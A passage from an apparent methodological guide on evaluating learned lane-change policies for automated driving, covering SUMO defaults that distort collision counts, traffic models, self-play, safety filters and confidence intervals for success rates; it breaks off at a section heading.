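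How much the surrounding vehicles respond to a lane change depends on the simulator. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that the IDM vehicles in nuPlan perceive only the vehicle ahead in their own lane. They ignore a car that is trying to move over from the next lane, then brake too hard once it has moved. This biases results against a policy that waits to be let in, which will wait a long time because these vehicles never make room in advance. It also favors a pushy policy, because they never speed up to close a gap and they reliably brake.

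The follower's reaction time matters just as much. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into the target lane at 22 m/s, 12 m ahead of a follower doing 30 m/s. The follower is closing at 8 m/s, so the TTC is 1.5 s. If it brakes at once, its required deceleration is

$$\frac{8^2}{2 \times 12} = 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is firm but unremarkable. If it takes a second to react, it has used up 8 m of the gap, and with 4 m left it needs

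$$\frac{8^2}{2 \times 4} = 8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, and few drivers would reach it instantly. The same decision succeeds in one simulator and probably ends in a crash in the other.

More generally, a follower with reaction time $\tau$ needs a deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2(d - v\tau)}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap at the moment of entry. If the follower can brake at up to 4.5 m/s², which is the default in the traffic that Lin, Xie and Liu used, it avoids the collision only if it reacts within 0.6 s.

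A pure IDM follower reacts immediately, and the formula puts no upper limit on its braking. With the "normal" settings from the earlier example, it would brake at about 137 m/s² here, or 14 times the acceleration of gravity. Followers that brake this hard would prevent a collision after almost any lane change. Simulators can cap the braking at a rate a real car could achieve. The report should state both the cap and the reaction time.

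### Simulator defaults that change the count

In SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, test results can depend heavily on settings that the tester left at their defaults. According to the *Safety* page of SUMO's documentation, every vehicle chooses its speed from the state of the traffic one simulation step earlier. The reaction time is therefore at least one step, which is 1 s by default. Many researchers shorten the step, and Lin, Xie and Liu use 0.1 s. In the example, changing the step from 1 s to 0.1 s reduces the braking that the follower needs from 8 m/s² to 2.9 m/s². The step length can therefore decide whether there is a crash, even though it looks like a choice about computing time. SUMO also lets testers set the interval between a driver's decisions separately from the step length.

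Other defaults prevent the policy from making mistakes. In SUMO, an outside program can command a vehicle to change lanes. According to SUMO's documentation page *Change Vehicle State*, the default lane-change mode, number 1621, carries out such a command only if it meets the simulator's safety constraints. The ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic also adjust their speeds to help. In this mode, a reckless policy can repeatedly command unsafe changes and cause hardly any collisions, so the tester can detect its recklessness only by counting the refused commands.

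The default mode also leaves SUMO's own lane-change model on, which can move the ego vehicle to follow the route, gain speed, keep right or let another vehicle in, as long as this doesn't conflict with a command. Some lane changes counted as successful may therefore be ones the policy never chose. Modes 512 and 256 both switch off these automatic changes. Mode 512 still enforces safe gaps, while mode 256 prevents only immediate collisions, so the policy can still move into a gap too small for the follower to brake in time. This makes mode 256 more informative for testing how well the policy judges gaps.

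SUMO has a similar safeguard for speed commands. By default, it limits the ego vehicle to the safe speed computed by the car-following model, even if the policy commands a higher one. A low rate of collisions with the leader may therefore be due more to this limit than to the policy.

What happens after a collision also affects the count:

| Setting | What SUMO does after a collision | How the count can go wrong |
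|---|---|---|
| Teleport (default) | Moves the follower to the next section of its route | A vehicle that crashed can still reach its destination and count as a success |
| Remove | Deletes both vehicles | A script that counts only finished episodes loses the crash |
| Warn | Issues a warning, and both vehicles drive on | The episode looks normal unless someone reads the warnings |
| None | Nothing | The episode looks normal |

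Suppose six of 100 episodes include a collision. The collision-free rate is 94%, but a script that only checks whether the ego vehicle arrived could report 100% under the default setting. Under "remove", a script that excludes unfinished episodes would report 94 successes out of 94, also 100%. The simple remedy is to read SUMO's list of collisions at every step and end the episode at the first collision that involves the ego vehicle.

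One default makes the collision count too high instead. SUMO registers a collision as soon as the gap falls below a vehicle's minimum gap, normally 2.5 m, even if the vehicles never touch. This is meant to expose faults in the default car-following model, which should never let the gap get that small. In the example, a follower that reacts at once must brake at 3.4 m/s² instead of 2.7 to avoid a "collision", and one that reacts after a second must brake at 21 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. Testers who want to count only physical contact can set the threshold to zero. Testers whose road model treats a merge as a junction also need to switch on collision checks inside junctions, which are off by default.

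### Varying the rule-based drivers

A policy trained among identical drivers can come to rely on their habits. Lin, Xie and Liu tried to prevent this by giving each SUMO vehicle its own random settings when it entered the road, a technique called domain randomisation. The desired time gap, for instance, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 s around a default of 1 s. They trained one policy in the default traffic, one in the randomised traffic, and one in traffic from LimSim, a more realistic simulator in which the vehicles near the ego vehicle plan a new path every half second. They tested each policy in all three kinds of traffic, on the motorway and at a merge. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision.

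| Road | Test traffic | Trained in default traffic | Trained in LimSim traffic | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Default | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motorway | LimSim | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Motorway | Randomised | 80.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |
| Merge | Default | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Merge | LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Merge | Randomised | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

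Each policy scored between 97.5% and 100% in the traffic it had trained in. Those six results alone would have made the policies look about equally good, but the policy trained in the default traffic collided in 44% of merges among randomised drivers.

Training in randomised traffic gave the most dependable results, but at the merge the resulting policy did worse in default traffic than the policy trained in it (91.6% against 98.5%). More realistic training traffic did not solve this problem either, since the policy trained in LimSim reached only 76.4% in default traffic.

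Traffic density also mattered. Lin, Xie and Liu raised the flow of vehicles in the LimSim motorway test by 43%, from 0.14 to 0.20 per second. The policy trained in default traffic then collided in 33.5% of episodes, up from 1.1%, while the one trained in randomised traffic stayed at 0.2% or below. The policy trained in randomised traffic drove about 0.6 m/s slower, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap.

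The randomised traffic was more aggressive than the default as well as more varied. Lin, Xie and Liu describe their ranges as close to the default settings, but two of the lane-change settings differ greatly. Drivers' eagerness to change lanes for speed has a default of 1 but averages 50 in the randomised traffic. Their assertiveness has a default of 1 but averages 3, and since SUMO divides the safe gap by this number, a typical randomised driver accepts a third of the usual gap. The results therefore cannot show whether the policies did worse because the traffic was more varied or because it was more aggressive. The default top speed of the other vehicles was also only 8.33 m/s (30 km/h), far below normal motorway speed.

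The design is still well worth copying. Anyone with a trained policy can vary the background drivers' settings, one at a time if possible, and report the success rate for each. If the rate drops sharply when following drivers keep a slightly shorter time gap, the policy isn't ready for real drivers, however well it does in the default traffic.

### Traffic learned from human driving

Learned traffic replaces the rules with a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. At each step, the network predicts how each vehicle will move from the positions of all the vehicles, and the simulator moves them accordingly. Because the recordings include people yielding, hesitating and changing lanes, the network can produce behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. This makes learned traffic the best of the three for testing whether a policy can negotiate a gap with a driver who has their own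 goals.

The evidence that learned traffic is more realistic is fairly good. *nuPlan-R* compares the distribution of TTC values in simulated traffic with the distribution in the recordings. The divergence it measured was about four times as large for IDM traffic as for the benchmark's learned traffic, and IDM traffic had too many long TTCs. Simulations may therefore produce too few near misses among IDM vehicles.

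Switching to learned traffic can also reverse a ranking. On nuPlan's harder test set, PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, beat a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner by 75.2 to 68.8 in IDM traffic. In the learned traffic of *nuPlan-R*, PDM-Closed lost by 67.3 to 75.7. *nuPlan-R* concludes that rule-based planners had been exploiting simplistic traffic. That is plausible, but Diffusion-Planner and the learned traffic are also the same type of model, both trained on human driving, so the planner may do well partly because the surrounding vehicles drive as it predicts.

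Hagedorn and colleagues made the same switch in the same simulator with a different traffic model, SMART, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all the overall scores fell, including those of learned planners in simple scenarios, whereas in *nuPlan-R* most learned planners improved. The two tests shared only some scenarios, and *nuPlan-R* uses its model to control only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle and replays the rest. "Learned traffic" evidently covers different test conditions, so a report should name the model and state how many vehicles it controlled.

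Hagedorn and colleagues found more encouraging results for lane changes. Many planners did better in scenarios with lane changes or turns once the other vehicles could react to them. Testing with IDM traffic had therefore overestimated these planners' overall performance but underestimated their ability to interact. In the hardest scenarios, learned planners failed abruptly, while rule-based ones still handled basic driving reasonably well.

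Learned traffic has its own weakness in safety evaluation. To make their runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always use the most probable movement that SMART predicts. Every follower therefore behaves like a typical driver, and the one driver in fifty who speeds up to block the gap never appears. Sampling from the model's predictions would include such drivers, but only as often as they appear in the recordings, and each scenario would need many runs.

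### Vehicles that learn together

In the tests so far, one vehicle learns and the rest are part of its surroundings. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several vehicles learn at once, and each has to adapt to others that are also changing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) places several learning vehicles on a two-lane motorway among simulated human drivers that follow the IDM and MOBIL. The learning vehicles share one neural network, but they can act differently because each uses its own observations as input.

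Each of their vehicles also receives the average of its own reward and those of its close neighbours. Suppose a lane change would raise the ego vehicle's reward by 0.3 and lower its new follower's by 0.5. The ego vehicle would change lanes if it maximised only its own reward, but the shared reward changes by (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1, so it stays in its lane. The effect is much like setting the politeness factor to 1 in MOBIL.

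The more vehicles a reward averages over, the less it reflects harm to any one of them. *LCS-TF* (Das and Won, 2023) rewards each vehicle for its own speed and for the average speed on the whole stretch of road. If there are 50 vehicles on the road and the ego vehicle slows one follower by 5 m/s, the average drops by just 0.1 m/s. The reward for traffic flow would barely change, although a separate safety term penalises getting too close. *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (Bi, He and Sun, 2024) goes further and coordinates the vehicles' decisions. Each vehicle selects actions that suit it, and a second network with information about the whole scene chooses a combination.

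Methods that train neighbouring vehicles to cooperate may be useful for fleets of connected vehicles, but they complicate the evaluation because a high success rate is partly due to the neighbours' help. A human driver in the target lane doesn't share the ego vehicle's reward and isn't connected to a coordinating network.

In self-play, copies of a single policy drive the ego vehicle and most or all of the others. This needs few or no recordings, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained alone among simulated traffic with versions that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six evaluations. They had twice as many training updates as the policy that trained alone, but did not consistently outperform it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What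 Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their self-play policies exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A test among copies could easily miss such faults, because all the vehicles have them.

Vehicles that learn together can also settle on conventions that human drivers don't know. For example, two cars may be level with each other in the left and right lanes of a three-lane motorway, both needing to move into the middle lane. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, neither gets there. Any tie-breaking rule, such as "the car on the left goes first", solves the problem, and training may arrive at one by chance. The rule works every time between copies of the policy, but a human driver on the right doesn't know it and may move over at the same moment.

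Self-play vehicles can hardly avoid adopting some convention for coordinating. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains vehicles to merge from a slip road, cites earlier work showing that no controller can rule out collisions if the vehicles decide independently and cannot coordinate. A perfect score among self-play vehicles is therefore a reason to ask how they coordinate and whether human drivers would do the same.

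Researchers can check for private conventions by mixing vehicles from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used it to test policies that first learned to imitate human drivers in one city and then practised by self-play in another. Success rates in cross-play were close to those among copies of the same policy, which the paper attributes to the human-like starting point and a penalty for drifting from it. *SPACeR* (2025) also ties self-play to a model of human driving, because policies trained only for reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. These are good reasons to prefer such methods, but cross-play only shows that the policies are compatible with each other. Vehicles that start from the same imitation of human drivers could also share its mistakes.

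*MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case of cooperative traffic, in which vehicles negotiate lane changes through a roadside computer. Each vehicle sends its intended manoeuvre to the computer, where a model that processes images and text approves, revises or rejects the plan, and a fixed check vetoes any conflict. The tests used two vehicles on an otherwise empty four-lane road in CARLA, with ten runs per scenario. When one vehicle had to cross to the far lane while the other stayed in its own, negotiation cut the average time from 38.6 s to 29.1 s compared with vehicles that didn't communicate. When the two had to cross each other's paths, the times were 39.5 s and 44.7 s, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

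The safety results are much less informative. In the crossing scenario, all four methods averaged 0.20 violations of a 5 m minimum distance, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Over ten runs, this means one run had two violations and the other nine had none. The system records about ten frames per second and counts each frame below the minimum distance as a violation, so each method spent a total of about a fifth of a second too close. The test also had no other traffic, so it can't show what happens when the follower is a human driver who takes no part in the negotiation.

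A tester can measure how much a policy depends on cooperation by rerunning the same episodes, each time replacing more of the cooperating vehicles with IDM vehicles or a learned model of human drivers. If the success rate falls steeply after the first few replacements, the policy was relying on its neighbours to cooperate.

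## Separate the learned policy from its safety filter

Like cooperative neighbours, a safety filter inside the ego vehicle can raise the success rate. The filter blocks or replaces the policy's actions that it classifies as unsafe, so the recorded drive reflects both the policy and the filter. With a perfect filter, even a policy that chose actions at random would never crash, so a collision-free rate of 100% would not show that the policy was skilled.

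Some published results come close to this extreme. Yan and colleagues trained a plain Q-learning policy for a two-lane motorway, and it avoided collisions in only 8.6% of test episodes. A similar policy with a safe-distance check on every action avoided them in 100%. They trained the two policies separately, so the second may also have learned to drive better, but we can't tell from its perfect score.

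### How a filter changes an action

Every filter needs a test that marks each available action as verified safe or not. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of using the result. Masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses. Action replacement lets the policy choose first and, if the choice fails the test, substitutes another action, such as a random verified one or a prepared emergency manoeuvre. Action projection substitutes the verified action closest to the one the policy chose, such as slightly gentler acceleration.

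A mask can completely hide a bad policy. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 90% to a left lane change, 6% to holding speed and 4% to slowing down, and the left change is unsafe. The mask removes the left change and rescales the other two probabilities to 60% and 40%. The log then shows the vehicle staying in its lane, so the policy appears to have made a sensible choice.

MoE-RM-SRL, a framework Yan and colleagues published in June 2026, builds its mask from four safe-distance tests, one each for the leader and follower in the current lane and in the target lane. If either vehicle in the target lane is too close, the mask forbids a lane change. In the current lane, a leader that is too close rules out speeding up or holding speed, and a follower that is too close rules out slowing down. When the mask rejects the main network's choice, the system uses a second network trained without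 that action. If the mask rejects the second network's choice too, the system uses a third trained without either rejected action. There are up to 11 such networks, which are the "mixture of experts" in the framework's name.

LA-RL, which Shu and colleagues built, is closer to projection. The planner that carries out the language model's lane choices calculates a margin $h$ to nearby vehicles (for a leader, the gap minus a safety distance that grows with speed) and requires

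$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h$$

at each step of 0.2 s, with $\gamma$ = 0.8. A margin of 10 m may therefore shrink to 2 m in one step and 0.4 m in the next, but never to zero. The language model doesn't choose a speed, so keeping a safe distance is the planner's work even when it carries out every lane choice.

SanDRA, a system by Lin and colleagues, uses reachability analysis to check driving actions proposed by a language model. The model, GPT-4o, ranks three combinations of a speed action and a lane action. Starting with the first, the program computes every position the ego vehicle could reach at each time step while carrying out the combination, and removes those that another vehicle could occupy. If no position is left at some step, the program rejects the combination and tries the next. If all three fail, the vehicle brakes.

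In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to "drive faster". GPT-4o first suggests moving right while accelerating, then moving right at constant speed. The program rejects both because the vehicle ahead would block every reachable position. It accepts the third suggestion, which is to slow down in the current lane. With traffic rules added to the test, the third suggestion also fails and the vehicle brakes to a stop.

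The result depends on how the program predicts the motion of other vehicles. One version of SanDRA assumes that they keep their present speed. The other uses set-based prediction, which covers everything they could do within stated limits, including accelerating at up to 12 m/s². If the same limit applies to braking, a car doing 25 m/s could be anywhere from 25 m to 55 m further on after 1.6 s. After 3 s, the range of possible positions would be about 100 m long, and few lane changes would pass. This is presumably why the set-based version predicts only 1.6 s ahead, which is less time than most lane changes take, while the other predicts 3 s ahead.

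### What the guarantees assume

A filter's safety guarantee usually works by induction. If the vehicle starts in a state with a verified action, and every verified action leads only to states with another verified action, the vehicle stays safe until the end of the episode. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this requires a safe starting state, limits on disturbances, and a model that covers everything the real vehicle and traffic might do. In practice, researchers often settle for "legal safety", which does not cover collisions that other drivers make unavoidable.

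The tests of all three systems give reason to doubt these assumptions. The filter of Yan and colleagues uses the simulator's exact data, and its safe distance seems to allow a reaction time of only 0.125 s, because one symbol is used for both the reaction time and the simulation step. A follower at 6 m/s that needs a full second to react would travel over 5 m further before braking than this allows. In many of SanDRA's scenarios, the ego vehicle starts too close to its leader, so the chain may lack a safe starting point. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a harder-braking version of the "slower" action instead of a verified emergency path.

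SanDRA's check also can't confirm that a drivable path exists. The program overestimates the set of positions the ego vehicle can reach, because an exact calculation is usually infeasible. An action is certainly unsafe if this set becomes empty, but some positions may remain even when there is no drivable path. The guarantee therefore also depends on the planner finding a path or on the emergency path.

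LA-RL's guarantee is weaker than its equation implies. The planner uses slack variables, which let it break the margin rule by adding a penalty to its calculations. The penalty strongly discourages violations but does not rule them out.

### Results with the filter in place

Yan and colleagues compared their framework with several others in CARLA. In the hardest two-lane test, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way in front of the ego vehicle. The "taken" column gives the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle took its exit.

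| Method | Two-lane, collision-free | Exit, collision-free | Exit, taken | Forced cut-ins, collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 8.6% | 62.1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| IDM takes over when unsafe | 89.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Safe-distance check | 100% | 99.7% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| MoE-RM-SRL | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 92.9% |

On the ordinary two-lane road, the simple check did as well as the full framework, so the 100% result there is not evidence that the extra networks help. They did help the vehicle take its exit, and they may have helped in the forced cut-ins. The second row shows how a filter can make a useless policy look safe, since the vehicle avoided a collision in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only one of a thousand.

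Removing the network-switching step lowered the collision-free rate with forced cut-ins from 92.9% to 38.8%. But that version was also trained without the step, so the drop doesn't show how the finished policy would drive with its filter switched off. On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic and collided in 13.4% of episodes with forced cut-ins. The surrounding cars started at only 5 to 6 m/s. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the filter overruled the main network.

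Lin and colleagues report how often SanDRA fell back on braking. They tested it in three kinds of motorway traffic, with ten starting scenes in each and three runs per scene. The table pools these 90 runs and averages the fallback rates. DiLu is the earlier language-model driver without this filter.

| Driver | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | none |
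| SanDRA, constant-speed prediction | 72 of 90 | 6.9% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 25.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 90 of 90 | 6.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 26.2% |

Without traffic rules, the two versions of SanDRA braked about equally often, but the constant-speed version crashed 18 times and the other never crashed. The difference came from what the filter assumed about other drivers, and the fallback rate alone would not have revealed it. In the easiest traffic, the constant-speed version crashed in five runs and DiLu in two, which is too few crashes to show that the filter did harm.

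The fallback rates would probably be far higher on a real road, because SanDRA is designed to brake when the language model answers too late. GPT-4o took 5.56 s on average to answer, while the vehicle made a decision every 0.2 s, so the simulator must have waited for the answers. A smaller model needed 0.67 s, which is still too slow.

Shu and colleagues tested LA-RL on a three-lane motorway in 100 episodes of 60 s at each traffic density. It succeeded in 100%, 98% and 84% of episodes in light, medium and dense traffic. Of the other learned policies, the one that did best in light traffic succeeded in 94%, 22% and 2% at the same densities. That policy hardly ever changed lanes, while LA-RL averaged between 2.7 and 3.9 lane changes. However, the two differed in language model, reward and planner, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Shu and colleagues don't report a run without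 the planner, or how often the planner departed from the language model's choice.

LA-RL and SanDRA were both tested against DiLu in four-lane traffic of the same density, which allows a rough comparison between them. In SanDRA's test, DiLu had a 93.3% success rate over six seconds, which converts to 71% over 30 seconds, assuming constant risk. DiLu scored 70% in LA-RL's 30-second test, so the two tests look about equally hard. LA-RL's 97.5% in that traffic converts to 99.5% over six seconds, and 30 runs are too few to distinguish that from SanDRA's 100%.

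### When no safe action remains

A filter can only choose among the actions that are physically possible. Suppose a car cuts in 8 m ahead of the ego vehicle and is travelling 10 m/s slower. The ego vehicle needs to brake at

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 8} = 6.25 \text{ m/s}^2$$

but SanDRA allows for at most 6 m/s². If there are cars alongside in the neighbouring lanes, every action fails the test, and the fallback runs because nothing else is left.

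Set-based prediction should keep the vehicle out of such states if it starts in a safe one and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Constant-speed prediction can lead the vehicle into them when a driver ahead brakes unexpectedly. Lin and colleagues say this is why crashes still happened despite frequent emergency braking.

The mask in MoE-RM-SRL covers 16 combinations of passed and failed tests. In three of them, the ego vehicle is too close to both its leader and its follower, and the target lane is blocked. The mask then permits only holding speed, although it forbids this in other cases where the leader is too close. Holding speed is marked "safe" in these three cases only as a default. At 10 m/s behind a leader doing 5 m/s, it closes a 10 m gap in two seconds.

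The planner in LA-RL handles the same problem with slack variables. Without them, the equations may have no solution in dense traffic, and the planner then produces no command. Shu and colleagues count this as a failure, along with collisions. They attribute the low scores of two older planners (3% and 10% in medium traffic) mainly to the lack of slack, so some of those failures may not have been collisions.

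Slack also has drawbacks. When Shu and colleagues lowered the planner's penalty for breaking the margin rule, success rates in three harder settings fell from 97.5% to 90%, from 92.5% to 87.5% and from 80% to 77.5%. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 episodes per setting, so the differences may amount to three, two and one episodes. An evaluator should check how often a planner used its slack, and how much it used, because the guarantee does not hold while slack is in use.

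### Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger itself. Suppose it selects an unsafe left lane change and the filter keeps the vehicle in its lane. The drive continues safely, and the learning method credits the resulting reward to the left change, which makes the policy more likely to select it again. Designers can counter this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every intervention, or by crediting the reward to the action the vehicle carried out.

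Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained policies depended on their safety filters by running each policy with its filter on and then off (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). They trained 880 policies on balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft. The table gives the success rates for docking with one type of filter, averaged over ten training runs.

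| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty reduced dependence in the two-dimensional task but also lowered success with the filter on. The pendulum policies showed no dependence. Whether a policy became dependent also varied between training runs that differed only in their random numbers, so a tester can't assume a retrained policy will behave like the last one.

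There is less evidence from lane changing. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an older policy, the teacher, take over from a learning policy when the learner drove too close to other vehicles. They made takeovers rarer as the learner improved. In medium traffic, the resulting policy crashed in 1% of episodes, compared with 6% when the takeover rule stayed fixed. The teacher alone also crashed in 1% of episodes, but the new policy drove faster, averaging 21.8 m/s compared with the teacher's 18.8 m/s.

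One could argue that dependence on the filter doesn't matter, because the manufacturer will deploy the whole system and nobody will switch the filter off. *FAITH* (2026), which tests filters on simulated control tasks, offers some support for this. Policies performed better when they were trained with the filter active, because they adapted to it and could account for what it would allow.

The reply is right about which result should decide whether a system is safe enough to release, but less convincing as a reason to skip the other tests. A filter that works perfectly on exact simulator data will make mistakes with real sensors. Suppose policy A selects an unsafe action in 1% of decisions and policy B in 30%. If the filter blocks all of these actions in simulation, both policies score 100%. If it misses 1% of them on the road, A carries out one unsafe action in 10,000 decisions and B 30.

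### The runs to ask for

An evaluator should ask for three runs in the same episodes: the trained policy with its filter off, the filter with a simple policy, and the two together. None of the three driving systems above comes with all of them. For mandatory changes, a good simple policy follows the leader with the IDM and requests the lane change at every decision until the filter allows it. Invented results might look like this:

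| Set-up | Collision-free | Reached the target lane safely | Decisions overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 80% | 76% | none |
| Filter with simple policy | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| Learned policy with filter | 99% | 94% | 8% |

Here the filter raises the learned policy's collision-free rate by 19 percentage points, while the learned policy's task success is only four points higher than the simple policy's. If the simple policy had also reached 94%, there would be little reason to prefer the learned one, except that the filter corrects it less often. The evaluator would need a fourth run, using a policy trained without the filter, to find out whether training with the filter caused the weakness in the first row.

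The report should give the intervention rate and the fallback rate separately. The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which the filter overruled the policy's first choice, and the fallback rate is the share in which the filter resorted to an emergency action. SanDRA's published rates are fallback rates, so they leave out every step in which the program rejected GPT-4o's first suggestion and accepted its second or third. A very high rate of either kind means the learned policy is hardly driving. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of simple control tasks, the filter intervened in 80.6% of steps in one variant.

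Interventions should also be counted per lane-change request. Suppose a policy makes 300 decisions in a minute, including four requests to change lanes, and the filter overrules three of those requests and nothing else. The intervention rate is 1% per decision but 75% per request. SanDRA's tests on recorded city traffic may show a similar difference. GPT-4o and the other models tested had their first suggestion accepted in 90.5% of cases where the human driver had stayed in lane, but in 83.9% where the driver had moved left and 74.3% where the driver had moved right. The last two percentages are consistent with just eight and five scenes, respectively, each tried seven times.

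With the filter off, the tester should still log which actions it would have rejected. An active filter keeps the vehicle away from dangerous situations, so its intervention rate can understate how often the policy would enter them without the filter.

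## Run enough simulations to support the reported rate

In the invented comparison of filters, the learned policy reached the target lane safely in 94% of episodes and the simple policy in 90%. If each had driven 100 episodes, that difference would be weak evidence that the learned policy is better. Two policies that both succeed 92% of the time in the long run will differ by four or more successes in roughly a third of such comparisons. A tester therefore needs to know how far a measured rate could be from the long-run rate. This margin depends mainly on the number of independent trials.

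### When no trial fails

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of trials in the long run. The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation 3/$n$ for $n$ above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications.

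The upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% after 50 episodes without a failure and 3% after 100. Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one lane change in a million takes about three million lane changes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/$n$, where $n$ is the total number of lane changes, so the tester needs about 4.7 million lane changes with no second failure. If the policy is retrained after a failure, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

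### An interval for rates near 100%

When some trials fail, the usual interval is the measured rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where many driving results lie. For example, its width is zero after 100 successes in 100 trials.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show how unreliable the 95% Wald interval can be. With a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time at 591 trials but only 79% of the time at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which happen about 15% of the time. At 592 trials, the interval for those tests ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate.

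For more than 40 trials, Brown and colleagues recommend a correction by Agresti and Coull. At 95% confidence, the tester adds two successes and two failures to the count. With $X$ successes in $n$ trials, the interval is

$$\tilde p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{n+4}}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{X+2}{n+4}$$

For 89 successes in 100 episodes, $\tilde p$ is 91/104, or 87.5%, and the margin is 6.4 percentage points. The table applies the formula to four of the collision-free rates that Anvar and colleagues measured over 100 episodes each.

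| Environment | Driver | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Trained policy | 89% | 81% to 94% |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 84% to 95% |
| Highway-fast | Trained policy | 79% | 70% to 86% |
| Highway-fast | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 87% to 97% |

These results are not enough to distinguish the 89% rate from the 91% rate. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 3,500 episodes per driver for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The intervals for 79% and 94% don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for that gap. When intervals overlap slightly, the true rates may still differ, and a direct test of the difference is a better way to check.

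Calculating an interval also requires a stated denominator. Ye and colleagues' 0.5% collision rate can't be based on their 50 rollouts, because 0.5% of 50 is a quarter of a collision. Ten collisions and seven missed exits in 2,000 lane-change tasks would produce both of their published rates, with an interval of 0.3% to 0.9% for collisions. One collision in 200 tasks would also give 0.5%, but the interval would extend to 3.1%.

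### What counts as an independent trial

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. If the policy and the traffic contain no randomness, 1,000 runs of a scenario produce the same drive 1,000 times, which is no more informative than one run. With some randomness, repeats add information, but less than new scenarios would. If the tester runs each scenario $m$ times, and the outcomes of runs in the same scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ runs are worth about

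$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. SanDRA's 90 collision-free runs, for example, came from 30 starting scenes with three runs each. As 90 independent trials, they would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 3.3%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 45 trials and the limit is 6.7%, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth 30 and the limit is 10%. Lane changes within one episode can be correlated too, since the ego vehicle may meet the same aggressive driver several times.

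Training adds another source of variation. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, affects the network's initial settings and the actions it tries during training. The same code with a different seed produces a different policy, which may drive noticeably better or worse. Anvar and colleagues trained their baseline with a single seed, so its 89% applies to one trained network, and a network trained with another seed could score well outside the interval in the table.

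Suppose a team trains four policies that differ only in their seeds, tests each for 1,000 episodes and gets success rates of 96%, 92%, 88% and 80%. The average is 89%. Treating the results as 4,000 independent trials gives an interval of 88% to 90%. A standard interval based on the spread between the four policies runs from 78% to 100%, and more test episodes would hardly narrow it. The wider interval applies to claims about the training method. If the team is deciding whether to release one of the policies, only that policy's episodes matter.

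Choosing the best seed also inflates the reported success rate. If ten policies all have a true success rate of 90% and each drives 100 episodes, the highest score will average about 94%. The team should test the chosen policy again on new episodes and report that result.

### Comparing two policies on the same scenarios

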